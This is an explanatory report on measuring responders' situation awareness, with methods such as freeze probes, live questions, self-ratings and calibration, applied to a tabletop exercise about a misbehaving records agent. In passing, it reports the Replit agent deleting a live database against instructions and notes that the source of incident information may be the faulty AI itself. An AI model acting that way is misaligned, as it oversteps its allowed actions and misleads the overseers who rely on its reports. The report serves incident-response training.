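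Other researchers have made much the same substitution while keeping the name "projection". Coolen and colleagues give the example of asking which treatment the team should prioritise. Nikolov, Perez and Mees (2024), in *Evaluation of Cyber Situation Awareness*, propose asking which backdoors (hidden ways back into a system) remain and how they affect future security, how to guard against similar attacks, and what the incident documentation should include. Of these, only the question about the effect on future security calls for a forecast. Whether a backdoor remains is a fact about the present, how to guard against similar attacks is a decision, and what to document is a matter of procedure.

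Qu and colleagues' complaint is fair when the question is "What will happen next?", because that question doesn't specify a period, an event or an assumption about what the responders will do. Designers can write questions that specify all three.

When a projection question has a fixed time window, its answer becomes right or wrong at a known moment. Endsley and Rodgers' list for air traffic controllers, for example, includes an aircraft's "projected position x at time t". The window should normally end before the exercise does, so that the outcome can occur during play, and it should be long enough for rival explanations to predict different outcomes. The records agent alters a record about every three minutes, so a two-minute window might contain no change even if the model were at fault.

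The forecast should also concern an observable event. Two markers could disagree about whether "the situation got worse", but they can check the log to see whether the agent changed another record without a ticket. Players must be able to predict the event from the situation. They would have no evidence that a journalist will call at minute 50, so a probe about the call would reward familiarity with exercises. Qu and colleagues had a related problem with a third incident, the arrival of a virtual ambulance. Only one of 36 participants tried to locate it, and most took the siren to mean the trial was over. The researchers left the ambulance trials out of their analysis.

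Predictions of what an opponent will do next are harder to mark than predictions of what a machine will do. *Multiteam Systems Handling Time-Sensitive Targets*, a study of military teams, included a projection question about the most likely terrorist preparations at a particular location. The right answer to such a question depends on the designers' view of the enemy, so several experts should answer it independently before the designers settle the answer key. If the experts disagree, the designers should drop the question.

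Forecasts also need to specify an assumed action, because responders change the future they are predicting. If a lead expects the agent to alter ten more records and switches it off, that forecast will be false. In *The influence of user interface design on task performance and situation awareness*, researchers used a game in which players repeatedly chose between a hot dog and a lobster. They asked what average score a player could expect from always choosing the hot dog, and offered one correct answer and three incorrect ones. Such a question is easy to mark because a game has fixed scoring rules.

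The designers of an AI incident exercise have to write the rules for the agent's behaviour. Before play, they can specify what the agent will do if staff leave it alone, replace its credential, remove its permission to edit or return to the previous model. Players will not choose every option, so some of these rules will never be used during play. Someone who knows the real system should therefore check that the rules are plausible, ideally by running a copy of the agent under each condition.

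Even a well-defined forecast may test little, because a lead can predict about ten more changes by extending the past rate without knowing the cause. *Endsley's taxonomy of Situation Awareness errors* lists relying too much on current trends as a projection error. To catch this error, the designers could tell players at the start that few tickets arrive after minute 50. A lead who realised that the agent acts only when it handles a ticket would then forecast fewer changes. Players can also get yes-or-no forecasts right by guessing. Someone tossing a coin would get two out of two right a quarter of the time.

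### How researchers built and checked published question sets

Coolen and colleagues wrote questions for three simulated emergencies on a children's ward: a head injury, a blocked bowel and a severe allergic reaction to a blood transfusion. They took the treatment goals from guidelines on paediatric life support and developed the questions through goal-directed task analysis. Each participant answered eight multiple-choice questions at each of two pauses. One perception question asked whether the child's oxygen saturation was above 95%, between 90% and 95%, or below 90%. One comprehension question asked whether the main problem concerned the airway, breathing, circulation or disability, which here means impaired brain function. A scoring key based on guidelines that doctors already accept is fairly easy to defend.

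Senior doctors, nurses and a statistician adapted these questions for a later trial, described in *Impact of a shared decision-making mHealth tool on caregivers’ team situational awareness* (Ehrler, Sahyoun and colleagues, 2021). The plan was to ask eight perception, four comprehension and four projection questions at each pause. Two investigators would mark every answer, and a third would settle disagreements. Numerical answers would count as correct if within 10% of the true value.

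That tolerance would not suit every quantity. For a child's oxygen saturation of 90%, it would allow answers from 81% to 99%, a range that overlaps all three of Coolen and colleagues' answer options. For 40 altered records, it would allow 36 to 44, which seems reasonable. Designers would do better to ask how large an error would change the player's decision.

Researchers can also check their questions before using them. For *Real-time assessment of triage nurse situational awareness (SA)*, a study of emergency nurses who decide which patients to treat first, researchers drafted 35 questions, tried them out and removed five that did not apply. Three experts then rated the relevance of the remaining 30, and the researchers dropped three that scored below 0.6. If the score was, as is usual, the share of experts who considered a question relevant, at most one of the three considered each dropped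 question relevant. Researchers can also try the questions on colleagues who know nothing about the scenario, because a question these colleagues can answer correctly measures general knowledge or good guessing instead of situational awareness.

In cyber defence, Nikolov and colleagues propose 15 to 20 questions about an attack that begins with a deceptive email and ends with stolen files. The perception questions cover details such as when the email arrived and when the malicious program ran. The comprehension questions cover how the attacker kept access and what data they wanted. Each answer scores 1 or 0, with a separate total for each level. Nikolov and colleagues had not yet tried the questions on participants.

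Other researchers have used a questionnaire for security analysts in actual exercises. In *Neurophysiological and emotional influences on team communication and metacognitive cyber situational awareness*, participants used seven-point scales to indicate how far an attack had progressed, how critical the system was, how severe the attack was and how urgently someone needed to act. The correct answer for severity was 7. The four items had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.771, which measures how closely the answers to different items correlate. That is good reliability, but it does not show that 7 was a better answer for severity than 6.

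The original questionnaire also asks analysts to draw the network. *A 3D mixed reality visualization of network topology and activity* instead asked participants to choose the most accurate of four diagrams. This is much easier to mark, but some people will recognise a diagram they could not have drawn.

### What AI incidents add

These question sets would miss much of what an incident lead needs to know about an AI system. Coolen and colleagues warn that their questions do not transfer directly even to other areas of medicine. The cyber questions assume a human attacker, but the records-agent exercise has none. None of the sample questions from these studies covers the model's version, recent changes to the AI system, the tools the system is allowed to use or whether staff can reproduce its behaviour.

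The model version matters because a supplier can update a model without the customer installing anything, so the company's own list of software changes may show nothing unusual on the day the agent starts to misbehave. A perception probe could ask which version handled the first altered record and whether that version is still running. Before minute 60, the best answer may be "I don't know, and I have asked the supplier", so the answer key should allow for it.

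The model may have changed, or someone may have edited the agent's standing instructions, connected it to a new tool or added a document to the collection it searches. A useful perception probe is "What changed in the 24 hours before the first altered record?" A comprehension probe can then be "Which of those changes could explain the pattern?" For example, a new rule about correcting customer details might explain it, but an edit to the wording of the agent's greeting probably could not.

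Tool permissions limit the harm an agent can do directly. If the records agent can edit records but cannot delete them or send emails, its next mistake will probably be another edit. Players must distinguish permissions from instructions. Replit's agent was able to delete Jason Lemkin's live database even though he had told it to change nothing. The permissions an agent has by design are static knowledge, which goal-directed task analysis leaves out. But a probe can cover what the agent can still do at minute 35, after the security team has begun to remove its access, because that is part of the current situation.

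The lead also needs to know where each piece of information came from. Endsley and Rodgers include the accuracy of information among the things a controller must comprehend, and in an AI incident the source may be the faulty system, as it was for Lemkin. If a lead answers that the agent has stopped changing records, the assessor should ask how they know, because the access log is better evidence than the agent's own statement.

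Finally, staff need to know whether they can reproduce the behaviour. This is harder than with most software because an AI agent may handle the same ticket differently each time. Suppose engineers replay a ticket 20 times on a copy of the agent and see no stray changes. If the fault appears in 5% of runs, there is still a 36% chance of 20 clean replays (0.95²⁰). A perception probe can cover how many replays staff have run and how many went wrong. A comprehension probe can test whether staff realise that this result does not rule out changed model behaviour. The lead would learn more from replaying the tickets many times on both the old and the new version. If only the new version made stray changes, a stolen credential would become much less likely as the cause. A planted instruction would remain possible, because the new version might be more susceptible to it.

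## Questioning staff during the exercise

Researchers ask most questions during the exercise because hindsight distorts players' memories of what they believed. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the control team pauses the exercise and hides the players' displays before asking. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the team asks while the players keep working with all their displays in view.

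### Freezing the exercise

Endsley devised SAGAT in the late 1980s, when she was working on fighter cockpits. Designers first prepare a set of questions on all three levels of awareness. Players learn beforehand that the exercise will stop from time to time, but not when or what the questions will be. The control team halts the simulation and blanks every display, and the players answer from memory without talking to one another. The team then restores the displays and resumes the simulation where it stopped. Salmon and colleagues describe a computer that selects the questions and records the answers, but paper works too.

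In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2022) questioned participants on paper. The 38 participants, all from the Air Force and aged 18 to 22, flew a mission of 30 to 45 minutes in a flight simulator. The researchers froze the simulation six times, for no more than five minutes each, and asked 38 questions in batches of four to eight. Participants turned to the right to write so they could not see the instruments. Each freeze came at the end of an examination topic, so an alert participant could have learned to expect it. Freezing at irregular moments avoids this.

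Markers score each answer as right or wrong by comparing it with the state of the simulation at the moment of the freeze. A player's SAGAT score is the number or share of correct answers, and normally doesn't depend on how long the answers take. Zhou and colleagues added up all 38 answers instead of scoring each level separately.

The score is meant to measure what a player has in mind when the displays disappear. A correct answer suggests that the player noticed or worked out the fact earlier and still knew it, although some will be lucky guesses. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the player may never have seen the fact, may have misread it, or may have forgotten it in the previous minute.

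### Asking while work continues

Francis Durso, a psychologist then at the University of Oklahoma, developed SPAM with colleagues in the 1990s. They reasoned that people do not need to memorise what they can look up. An air traffic controller with good awareness may not remember an aircraft's call sign but knows where to find it. Such a person should answer a question about the situation quickly, either from memory or by looking in the right place. In SPAM, the questioner therefore leaves the displays on and times the answer.

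Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, questioned controllers by telephone. The controllers knew that some calls on their landline would come from the researchers. When a controller picked up, the experimenter read a question and started a timer, then stopped it when the controller answered. The controllers took almost ten seconds to pick up and about four more to answer.

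This procedure measures how long a player takes to pick up, how long they take to answer, and whether the answer is correct. Accuracy usually varies less between players than it does in SAGAT, because players can check the display. Answer time is therefore the main measure of awareness, and researchers normally count it only when the answer is correct. Otherwise a player who guessed instantly would appear more aware than one who checked.

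The time to pick up is used to measure workload, on the debatable assumption that busy people let the phone ring. In an earlier scenario, Durso and colleagues had planted errors for the same controllers to catch, such as a pilot who repeated an instruction wrongly. The controllers who later took longest to answer the phone had caught more of these errors. The researchers suggested that people who concentrate on the present situation are reluctant to turn away from it. An incident lead who lets the phone ring for 20 seconds may therefore be overwhelmed, or may be reading an important log entry.

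Answer times are also harder to interpret in an AI incident than in air traffic control. The controllers chose between two answers and could find the information on their usual displays. An incident lead asked which model version handled the first altered record may have to open two programs and search a log. The time then depends partly on the quality of the search tool and the lead's access rights. Organisers can reasonably compare the times of players who answered the same question with the same tools, but not those of an engineer and a lawyer.

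### A comparison on the same controllers

Durso and colleagues tried both methods on 12 instructors with an average of almost 19 years in air traffic control. Each instructor handled three half-hour simulated scenarios of similar difficulty. The researchers used SAGAT in one, SPAM in another and a self-rating scale in the third, and varied which method went with which scenario. In the SAGAT and SPAM scenarios, the instructors answered three questions about the present, such as "Which has the lower altitude, TWA799 or AAL957?", and three about the future, such as whether two aircraft would get in each other's way. The form of SAGAT was unusual because each freeze contained only one question.

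The researchers then tested whether the scores predicted performance. An expert watched each session and counted the aspects of the instructor's work that were less than satisfactory. At the end, the expert also counted the control actions still needed to move every aircraft safely out of the sector, with fewer actions indicating more efficient work.

| Measure of performance | Variation that the SAGAT model explained | Variation that the SPAM model explained |
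|---|---|---|
| Expert's evaluation | 14%, from correct answers about the future | 53%, from correct answers about the present and a rating of mental demand |
| Actions remaining | 74%, from answers about the present and future and a rating of effort | 13%, from the time taken to answer questions about the future |

Oddly, instructors who answered more SAGAT questions about the present correctly had more actions left, while those who answered more questions about the future correctly had fewer. The 74% figure does not show this difference. The four instructors who did well on the present and badly on the future averaged 24 actions left, and the two with the opposite pattern averaged eight. Durso and colleagues concluded that a controller who focuses too much on the present may neglect the future. An incident lead could make the same mistake by learning the details of all 40 altered records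 without asking what the agent will do next.

This is a good reason to report projection separately, since a single total would have combined scores that pointed in opposite directions. It is weak evidence for preferring either method, because the study had only 12 participants and its statistical procedure admitted predictors at a significance level of 0.15 instead of the usual 0.05. An instructor also counted as good at a type of question after getting two of the three right. Each question had two possible answers, so someone guessing at random would have reached that mark half the time.

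Other evidence links the scores to performance. Strybel and colleagues cite a finding by Durso's group that SPAM answer times predicted how well novice controllers performed, even after the researchers allowed for differences in cognitive skill. The answer times therefore seem to reflect more than cognitive skill. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combines 87 studies, reports a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance.

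### Disruption

Critics of SAGAT object that a freeze interrupts the work it is supposed to measure. A player who has spent four minutes filling in a form may return thinking more clearly, or may have forgotten what they were doing. Endsley tested this with fighter pilots in experiments published in 1995. Up to three freezes of up to two minutes each, in a trial of about 15 minutes, had no detectable effect on the pilots' performance. This is encouraging for incident response, which is slower than flying a simulated fighter and gives staff more time to recover their place. But a small experiment can miss a modest effect, and staff in an AI incident are often in the middle of a conversation when the freeze comes.

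SPAM avoids the freeze but gives people an extra task while events continue. Zhang (2016) tested it on air traffic control students in a realistic simulation, with a "ready" signal before each question. The students performed worse just after the questions than just before them, and worse than during the same periods of a session without questions, so the signal apparently did not prevent the questions from disrupting their work.

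A freeze may therefore hinder a player less than a live question does, because the player misses nothing while the simulation is stopped. How much a live question hinders a player depends on the pace of the work. Fifteen seconds on the phone can matter to an air traffic controller handling 20 aircraft, but will rarely matter to an engineer who is searching a log for an hour, unless the call comes just as the supplier is explaining what changed.

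Some exercises cannot stop. If an organisation rehearses on live systems, customers will still be using them during a freeze. Endsley herself accepts this limit in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which she co-authored. The paper examines brain recordings as an alternative because freezes restrict SAGAT's use in real-world settings. Salmon and colleagues make a similar point about military and emergency command, where people work in several places at once and a measure has to reach all of them at the same time. Live questions may be the only practical choice for an AI incident exercise spread over three offices.

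### Memory

A more basic objection is that SAGAT measures memory. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* (Linkov and Vanžura, 2021) describes an experiment in which experienced drivers answered more questions correctly than novices after the screen went black, but not when the last image stayed on the screen.

The experiment shows that hiding the display changes the result, but it does not show that the score measures only memory. The experienced drivers may merely have remembered more, but a still image gives novices time to find a cyclist they had not noticed while driving, which would hide a real difference in awareness. People also tend to remember a scene better when they understand it, as chess masters remember positions from real games.

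The study by Zhou and colleagues raises the same problem. For two weeks, 20 participants practised a demanding memory task for 40 minutes, six times a week. They watched squares appear in a grid while hearing numbers, and pressed a key whenever a square or number matched the one a set number of steps earlier. Their SAGAT scores rose significantly, while those of 18 participants in a control group did not.

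Zhou and colleagues concluded that the training had improved awareness. That is possible, because a pilot has to hold several readings in mind to make sense of them. The training may also have helped participants retain facts until they could write them down. Trained participants rated their own understanding of the flight more highly, which supports the conclusion a little. A measure that did not depend on recall, such as how quickly the pilots dealt with simulated faults, would help establish whether awareness had improved.

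For incident response, the best answer to the memory objection is to test recall only of facts that everyone needs to know without looking them up, such as whether the agent is still running. Designers can let players consult their notes for other details, such as a 12-digit ticket number that is in the log, as long as every player works under the same rule.

### Questions as hints

Any probe can show players what the designers consider important. If the control team asks about an unusual login, a player who had ignored it will probably go and look. SAGAT usually guards against this by asking about many parts of the situation at each freeze, so that no single topic stands out. This works well in a cockpit with dozens of instruments, but an AI incident exercise with three injects has far fewer topics. In the records-agent exercise, a question at minute 20 about the model version would nearly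 give away the cause.

Live questions can also affect the exercise itself. *Reactivity Effects of Situational Awareness SPAM Questionnaires on Enroute ATC* (2026) describes an experiment on people with no experience of air traffic control. One group answered questions only about perception, another only about comprehension and a third only about projection. A fourth answered all three kinds, and a control group answered none. The questions affected the scenario participants were working on at the time, and the effect depended on which level of situational awareness the questions covered.

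Asking staff questions during the exercise may help with training, because questions about the future could encourage them to think ahead. But it also means that scores from later freezes partly reflect the earlier questions. To find out how staff would do without prompting, an organisation could have one group answer probes throughout the exercise and another answer them only once, near the end. If the two groups give similar answers at that last freeze, the earlier questions probably had little effect.

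Linkov and Vanžura list further criticisms of SAGAT. A single freeze captures awareness at one moment and may miss how it changes, although several freezes partly solve this. SAGAT also misses knowledge that a person acts on but cannot put into words. This matters less for an incident lead, who has to explain the situation to colleagues anyway, than for a driver who brakes before knowing why.

### Endsley's review of 243 studies

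Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis of 243 studies compared SAGAT with SPAM and addressed most of these objections. She examined sensitivity, which is whether scores respond to changes that should affect awareness, such as a better display or more training. She found SAGAT more sensitive, but the two predicted performance about equally well. She also concluded that SAGAT neither depended too heavily on memory nor disrupted the work, and that disruption was more of a problem with SPAM. Linkov and Vanžura likewise report that the studies she reviewed found no harm to performance from SAGAT.

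Endsley was judging her own method against its main rival, so her decisions about which studies to include and how to classify their results deserve extra scrutiny. Her review also depends on which studies were published. Researchers who test a new display and find no difference in SAGAT scores may never publish, which would make SAGAT look more sensitive than it is. The same bias would affect SPAM, so it does not by itself explain the gap between them. The review is a good reason to use freezes where an exercise allows them. However, most research on these methods concerns people who operate vehicles or monitor equipment, so it is unclear whether freezes work equally well for a team of lawyers and engineers who are arguing about an AI agent.

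### Probes in cyber exercises

Cyber defence is the closest established field to AI incident response, but direct measurement is still uncommon there. *Understanding Situation Awareness in SOCs, A Systematic Literature Review* covers security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's networks for attacks. It found some precise measures in research on new tools, but concluded that the field generally relied too much on indirect ones. Schuster and colleagues are still developing their measure for cybersecurity professionals.

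In 2024, Nikolov and colleagues published a detailed plan for using SAGAT in this setting. Analysts would search for an attack in a simulated network, where software generates ordinary traffic to hide the suspicious activity. The attacker is an outsider in one scenario; in the other, a disgruntled employee copies confidential files to file-sharing sites and then tries to blackmail the company.

Before starting, participants would describe their experience and technical skills so that the researchers could account for these in the scoring. Five freezes would follow at random moments after the first four minutes, with enough time between them for the analysts to explore the data. At each freeze, an online form would fill the participant's screen. A discussion at the end would cover what people had overlooked.

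An on-screen form hides the data only if the analyst has one screen and cannot switch windows. Random timing can also make a question meaningless, because an analyst cannot say which files the employee has copied if the freeze comes before the copying. The control team would therefore need a version of the questionnaire for each stage of the attack. Until more researchers publish results from exercises like these, organisers have to rely mainly on evidence from cockpits, radar rooms and driving simulators.

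### What changes in a tabletop exercise

A tabletop exercise is easy to freeze because the facilitator already pauses between injects, and there is no simulation to halt and usually no display to hide. Players often have printed injects and their own notes. The facilitator can ask them to turn these over, or can skip questions they could answer by reading them. A stop for questions will also surprise players less than it would in a simulator, which may make it less disruptive.

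The main danger is that players hear one another's answers. If the facilitator asks players in turn and the head of security says "stolen credential", the next three may agree out of politeness or because they assume the head of security knows best. The scores would then show whom people defer to. Players should therefore write their answers alone, in silence, on sheets marked with their role and the exercise minute. The facilitator collects the sheets before anyone speaks and does not comment on them, since even a remark such as "interesting, we have some disagreement" would reveal that the answers differ.

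SPAM is poorly suited to tabletop exercises. Players work by talking, so a player who leaves the table to answer a question misses part of the discussion, and one who answers at the table is overheard. Answer times also mean little, because a player may just be waiting for a colleague to finish a sentence. Pausing the exercise so that everyone can write down their answers takes a few minutes of the whole group's time but treats all the players alike.

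Writing down answers can also change the discussion that follows. A player who has written "stolen credential" may defend that answer more stubbornly, and one who could not answer a question may raise it with the group as soon as play resumes. An observer can note which topics come up in the first few minutes after each freeze, so that the organisers do not later credit the players with ideas that came from the questions.

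### Where to freeze the records-agent exercise

Purely random freezes would not suit the records-agent exercise well. It has only three injects, and a random schedule might put every freeze before the login or interrupt the supplier's message. The designers can instead choose when to freeze the exercise and keep those times secret.

| Exercise minute | What has happened since the last freeze | Why freeze here |
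|---|---|---|
| 20 | Players have learned of the 40 changes and discussed them | To record their understanding before the misleading login |
| 35 | The logs have shown the unusual login | To see how far the login has changed their minds |
| 50 | No new inject has arrived | To see whether they are checking what the agent is doing now |
| 65 | The supplier has reported its update | To see whether they revise their explanation |

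The freeze at minute 20 provides a baseline. Without it, nobody could tell whether a player who blames an intruder at minute 35 was reacting to the login or had suspected an intruder from the start. The freezes at minutes 35 and 65 each come five minutes after an inject, which gives players time to ask questions and think.

The freeze at minute 50 also keeps players from learning to expect questions only after news, and it could reveal more than the other freezes. If security replaces the credential at minute 40 and the agent carries on with the new one, it will alter about three more records by minute 50 at its usual pace. Anyone who checks the log then, ten minutes before the supplier calls, can see that the changes have continued, which is strong evidence against an intruder with the old credential. A good probe here is "Has the agent changed any records without a ticket since minute 40,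 and how do you know?" In a tabletop, the control team should give the log information only to players who ask for it.

The order of the questions matters too. At minute 20, the probes should not mention credentials or model versions. At minute 35, the probe about what would happen if security replaced the credential should come last on the sheet, because it could give someone the idea. If nobody suggested replacing the credential before the freeze and somebody does straight afterwards, the organisers should assume that the question prompted it. Questions about the model version can wait until minute 65, when the supplier has already raised the subject.

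Each freeze might take four minutes for six probes, so the four freezes would take 16 minutes. The exercise clock should stop during freezes so that the injects still arrive at their planned minutes. At minute 65, players would forecast what the agent will do between minutes 70 and 100, so play has to continue until minute 100. With the freezes, the exercise would last just under two hours.

When the control team freezes a simulation, it must stop the agent as well as the clock. An agent that kept running through a four-minute freeze would probably alter one or two more records while nobody could watch. The team also needs to record the actual state of the simulation at each freeze, because the players' decisions affect the correct answers. For example, if the players shut the agent down at minute 10, a player who says at minute 50 that it has changed nothing since minute 40 is right.

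In a simulation, the control team can also ask a live question between freezes. At minute 45, one of its members could telephone the incident lead, playing the company's chief executive, and ask, "Is it still happening?" Chief executives do ask this, so the call would not feel like a test. The team could time the answer and check it against the log. It would have to make the same call at the same minute in every run, because the question might prompt the lead to look at the log just before the freeze at minute 50.

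## Self-ratings, confidence and probability judgements

Marking an answer to a probe right or wrong does not show how sure the player was. Asked at minute 50 of the records-agent exercise whether the agent is still changing records, one player may know from the log that it is, while another guesses. Both get a 1 for answering "yes", but the first will press for a shutdown and the second may let a colleague talk them out of it. Researchers have therefore also asked people to rate their own awareness, to give a confidence rating with each answer, or to state how likely they think each explanation is.

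### The Situation Awareness Rating Technique

The best-known self-rating method is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which R. M. Taylor published in 1990 for use with pilots. It had the most validation studies of the self-rating methods that Salmon and colleagues reviewed. After the exercise, participants rate ten aspects of the experience, divided into three groups, from 1 (low) to 7 (high).

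| Group | What participants rate |
|---|---|
| Demand on attention | How unstable, complex and variable the situation was |
| Supply of attention | How alert they were, how hard they concentrated, how they focused their attention and how much mental capacity they had to spare |
| Understanding | How much information they had, how good it was and how familiar the situation was |

The formula for the score is:

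awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

In the full version, the organisers first add up the ratings in each group, so scores run from −14 to 46. In a shorter version, participants give one rating for each of demand, supply and understanding, and scores run from −5 to 13.

Suppose the incident lead in the records-agent exercise fills in the short version and gives understanding a 5, demand a 6 and supply a 4, for a score of 5 − (6 − 4) = 3. A communications officer who spent most of the exercise waiting for news also gives understanding a 5, but gives demand a 2 and supply a 5, for a score of 5 − (2 − 5) = 8. Both feel they understood the incident equally well, but the officer's score is much higher because the officer had less to do.

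Taylor reasoned that people lose track when a situation demands more attention than they can give it. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found evidence for this link. When people operated unmanned vehicles in an inspection task, their awareness fell by about 20% as their workload rose. But the link is built into SART's scoring, so SART can't be used to test it. If an organisation used SART to find out whether busier staff are less aware, the scores would fall as demand rose, even if everyone understood the incident just as well as before.

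The supply ratings have a similar flaw. An engineer who spends an hour concentrating on the wrong log will report high concentration, which raises the score.

### What people cannot rate

The main objection to every self-rating is that people cannot take into account what they do not know they missed. A player who never heard about the unusual login may find the incident simple and rate their understanding at 7, while a colleague who has spotted the login but cannot explain it rates theirs at 3, despite knowing more.

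Evidence from other fields supports the objection. McAnally, Morris and Best (2017), in *Metacognitive monitoring and control in visual change detection*, cite a comparison of SART with the freeze method, SAGAT, in which SART scores correlated with people's confidence and with how well they thought they had performed, but not with their SAGAT scores. However, Edgar, Catherwood and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA)*, note that the correlation between actual and perceived awareness varies from study to study.

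Hindsight can also distort ratings made at the end of an exercise. One weakness of these ratings that Salmon and colleagues list is that participants forget periods when their awareness was low.

Self-ratings are still worth collecting as a measure of how well staff feel they understand the situation, because people act on what they think they know. McGuinness (2004), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)*, distinguishes actual awareness from perceived awareness and argues that both affect decisions. A commander who realises their picture of a battle is incomplete may send out scouts, whereas one with the same picture but no doubts may attack. Similarly, an incident lead who feels lost will probably call the supplier earlier than one who feels in control.

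For this purpose, the understanding rating is more useful on its own than as part of the SART formula. Players can give it in a few seconds at each freeze, before they know the outcome. Organisers can then compare it with the probe scores to find players who felt they understood the incident but got most of the answers wrong.

The Crew Awareness Rating Scale, which McGuinness developed with a colleague, may suit these exercises better than SART. Staff rate separately how easily they could identify, understand and foresee what mattered, which matches the three levels of awareness, and they rate mental effort separately too. But Salmon and colleagues found only two validation studies of the scale. Another option is CC-SART, an extension of SART that measures understanding in more detail. According to *Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART)*, people may need extra training to use CC-SART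 because its dimensions are more abstract.

### Confidence in each answer

A general rating of understanding does not show which facts a player is unsure of. McGuinness, of the defence company BAE Systems, addressed this in a method called QUASA by adding a confidence rating to every probe. Participants read a statement such as "A column of enemy tanks is now leaving the city", mark it true or false, and rate their confidence on a five-level scale from very low to very high.

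The largest test that McGuinness describes took place in February 2003, during a two-week military experiment led by the US Joint Forces Command. Teams in five countries worked online to build a shared picture of a fictional crisis. Every two hours, the players stopped to judge five statements without consulting the database or each other. Players who did not know an answer had to guess and mark their confidence as very low. By the end, 45 of the 58 players had judged at least 100 statements each.

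Half of the statements were true. The researchers first showed the statements to people who knew nothing about the scenario, to check that the wording did not give the answer away. An analyst in Germany then checked that non-native speakers of English would understand them, and an intelligence specialist judged whether each one mattered to the operation.

All five teams judged about 71% of the statements correctly, but one, which McGuinness calls team A, was more inclined to answer "true". It accepted 81% of the true statements, compared with an average of 68% for the other four teams, and 45% of the false ones, more than any other team. Team A would have ranked first in an exercise with only true statements, so designers need to include false ones too.

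Writing good false statements is harder than writing true ones. Edgar and colleagues, who developed a later version of the method, suggest asking how large an error would matter. If a pilot needs to know the aircraft's height to within 50 metres, a false statement can be wrong by 51 metres. They also prefer affirmative statements to negative ones. In the records-agent exercise, "The agent has changed at least one record without a ticket since minute 40" would therefore be better than "The agent has changed no records without a ticket since minute 40".

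Vague wording can make a statement unusable. When Edgar and colleagues tested 42 statements about a simulated factory fire on 35 firefighters, only about 10% gave the expected answer to "There was only a small amount of storage". Random guessing would have produced about 50%, so the firefighters had probably read "small" differently from the officer who wrote the statement. The researchers dropped it.

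### Calibration

Organisers can use confidence ratings to measure calibration. A well-calibrated player is right about 70% of the time when 70% confident. To check this, they group a player's answers by stated confidence and calculate the share of correct answers in each group. They can also calculate a bias score, which is average confidence minus the share of correct answers. A player who is 85% confident on average and gets 71% of answers right has a bias of +14 percentage points and is overconfident. A negative bias means underconfidence.

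All five teams in the 2003 experiment came out as underconfident. Team A had a bias of −26 points, while the two best-calibrated teams had biases of −7 and −8. These figures depend on how McGuinness converted five verbal ratings into numbers. Team A got about 71% of answers correct, so its average confidence must have been around 45%. Taken literally, this makes little sense for true-or-false questions, because even someone guessing has a 50% chance of being right. So at least some of the underconfidence probably came from the scale. Asking for a percentage between 50 and 100 avoids the conversion, although McGuinness cites research in which people rated their confidence better as high or low than on a continuous scale.

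McAnally and colleagues showed ten people with no relevant expertise a display resembling a radar screen, which went blank for a quarter of a second and came back either unchanged or with one symbol altered. In each of 480 trials, participants said whether anything had changed and how likely they were to be right, as a percentage. They noticed about 76% of the changes and, when nothing had changed, correctly said so about 82% of the time. Their confidence matched their accuracy fairly well.

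However, errors in opposite directions can offset each other in an average. These observers tended to be about 7 points overconfident when a symbol had changed and 4 or 5 points underconfident when nothing had. Neither gap was statistically significant on its own, but the difference between them was. An incident lead might likewise be overconfident about the cause of a fault and underconfident about the number of altered records, yet have an average bias close to zero.

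Confidence can also lag behind events. In an experiment by Edgar and colleagues, participants learned from feedback which abstract patterns belonged to a hidden category. Halfway through the 104 trials, the researchers changed the category without telling them. The participants' ability to tell which patterns belonged fell sharply, and their confidence fell shortly afterwards.

In a second experiment, participants judged which people in photographs of city streets were a "potential threat". For some participants, the right answer at first depended only on whether the person was carrying a bag. When the researchers reversed this rule, participants' accuracy fell sharply but their confidence stayed roughly the same, even though they learned after every answer whether it was right. Edgar and colleagues suggest that the mention of terrorism had led participants to rely on their existing ideas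 of what a threat looks like.

The analysis covered only people who had learned the first rule, and learning a hidden rule differs from responding to an incident. But staff face much the same problem when a supplier updates an AI agent overnight. People who have supervised the agent for months may still trust their sense of how it behaves after the update, and a confidence rating beside each probe would show whether they do.

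### The Norwegian cadet study

Little research has measured both confidence and awareness in cyber exercises. The most detailed study is *Neurophysiological and emotional influences on team communication and metacognitive cyber situational awareness*, published in January 2023. The researchers recruited 36 cadets at the Norwegian Defence University College's Cyber Academy and excluded four because of missing questionnaires or a measurement error. The other 32 took part in a yearly exercise in which teams of six investigated an intrusion into a military network. The teams prepared for two days and then worked on the intrusion for three, from eight in the morning until ten at night.

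At about 7.30 each morning, the cadets predicted on a scale from 0% to 100% how well they and their team would do. At about 9.00 each evening, they judged how well they had done and answered the four seven-point awareness questions about the attack and the affected system. On each question, they scored 1 if their answer matched the key exactly and 0 for any other answer or a blank.

Over the three days, the share of correct answers rose from 10% to 27% and then 33%. The first day's score was below the 14% expected from random guessing. The researchers explain that the cadets had spent most of that day installing sensors and could not yet have made an informed judgement about the attack's severity. The strict marking also kept scores low, because a cadet who rated the severity at 6 instead of 7 received no credit.

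To measure how accurate the predictions were, the researchers put both the prediction and the awareness score on a scale from 0 to 100, squared the difference and divided it by 100. A score of zero means the prediction was perfect. A cadet who predicted 70 and got one of the four questions right (25%) would score (25 − 70)² / 100 = 20.25.

The main finding on awareness was that cadets who answered more questions correctly also made more accurate predictions. The researchers take this as support for the view that people need insight into their own thinking to build accurate awareness. The formula could explain this more simply. Suppose a second cadet also predicted 70 but got two questions right. This cadet's error would be (50 − 70)² / 100 = 4, far lower than the first cadet's, although both made the same prediction and so showed the same insight. Most cadets probably expected to do better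 than 33%. If so, those with more correct answers would usually have had smaller errors, regardless of their insight.

The predictions and the awareness questions also covered different things. The researchers acknowledge that a cadet asked "How well do you think you will do?" at breakfast may think about leadership, which the instructors were also assessing. A prediction made before the day's events also differs from confidence in a particular answer. A cadet might expect to do badly and still be rightly certain that evening that the attack is severe.

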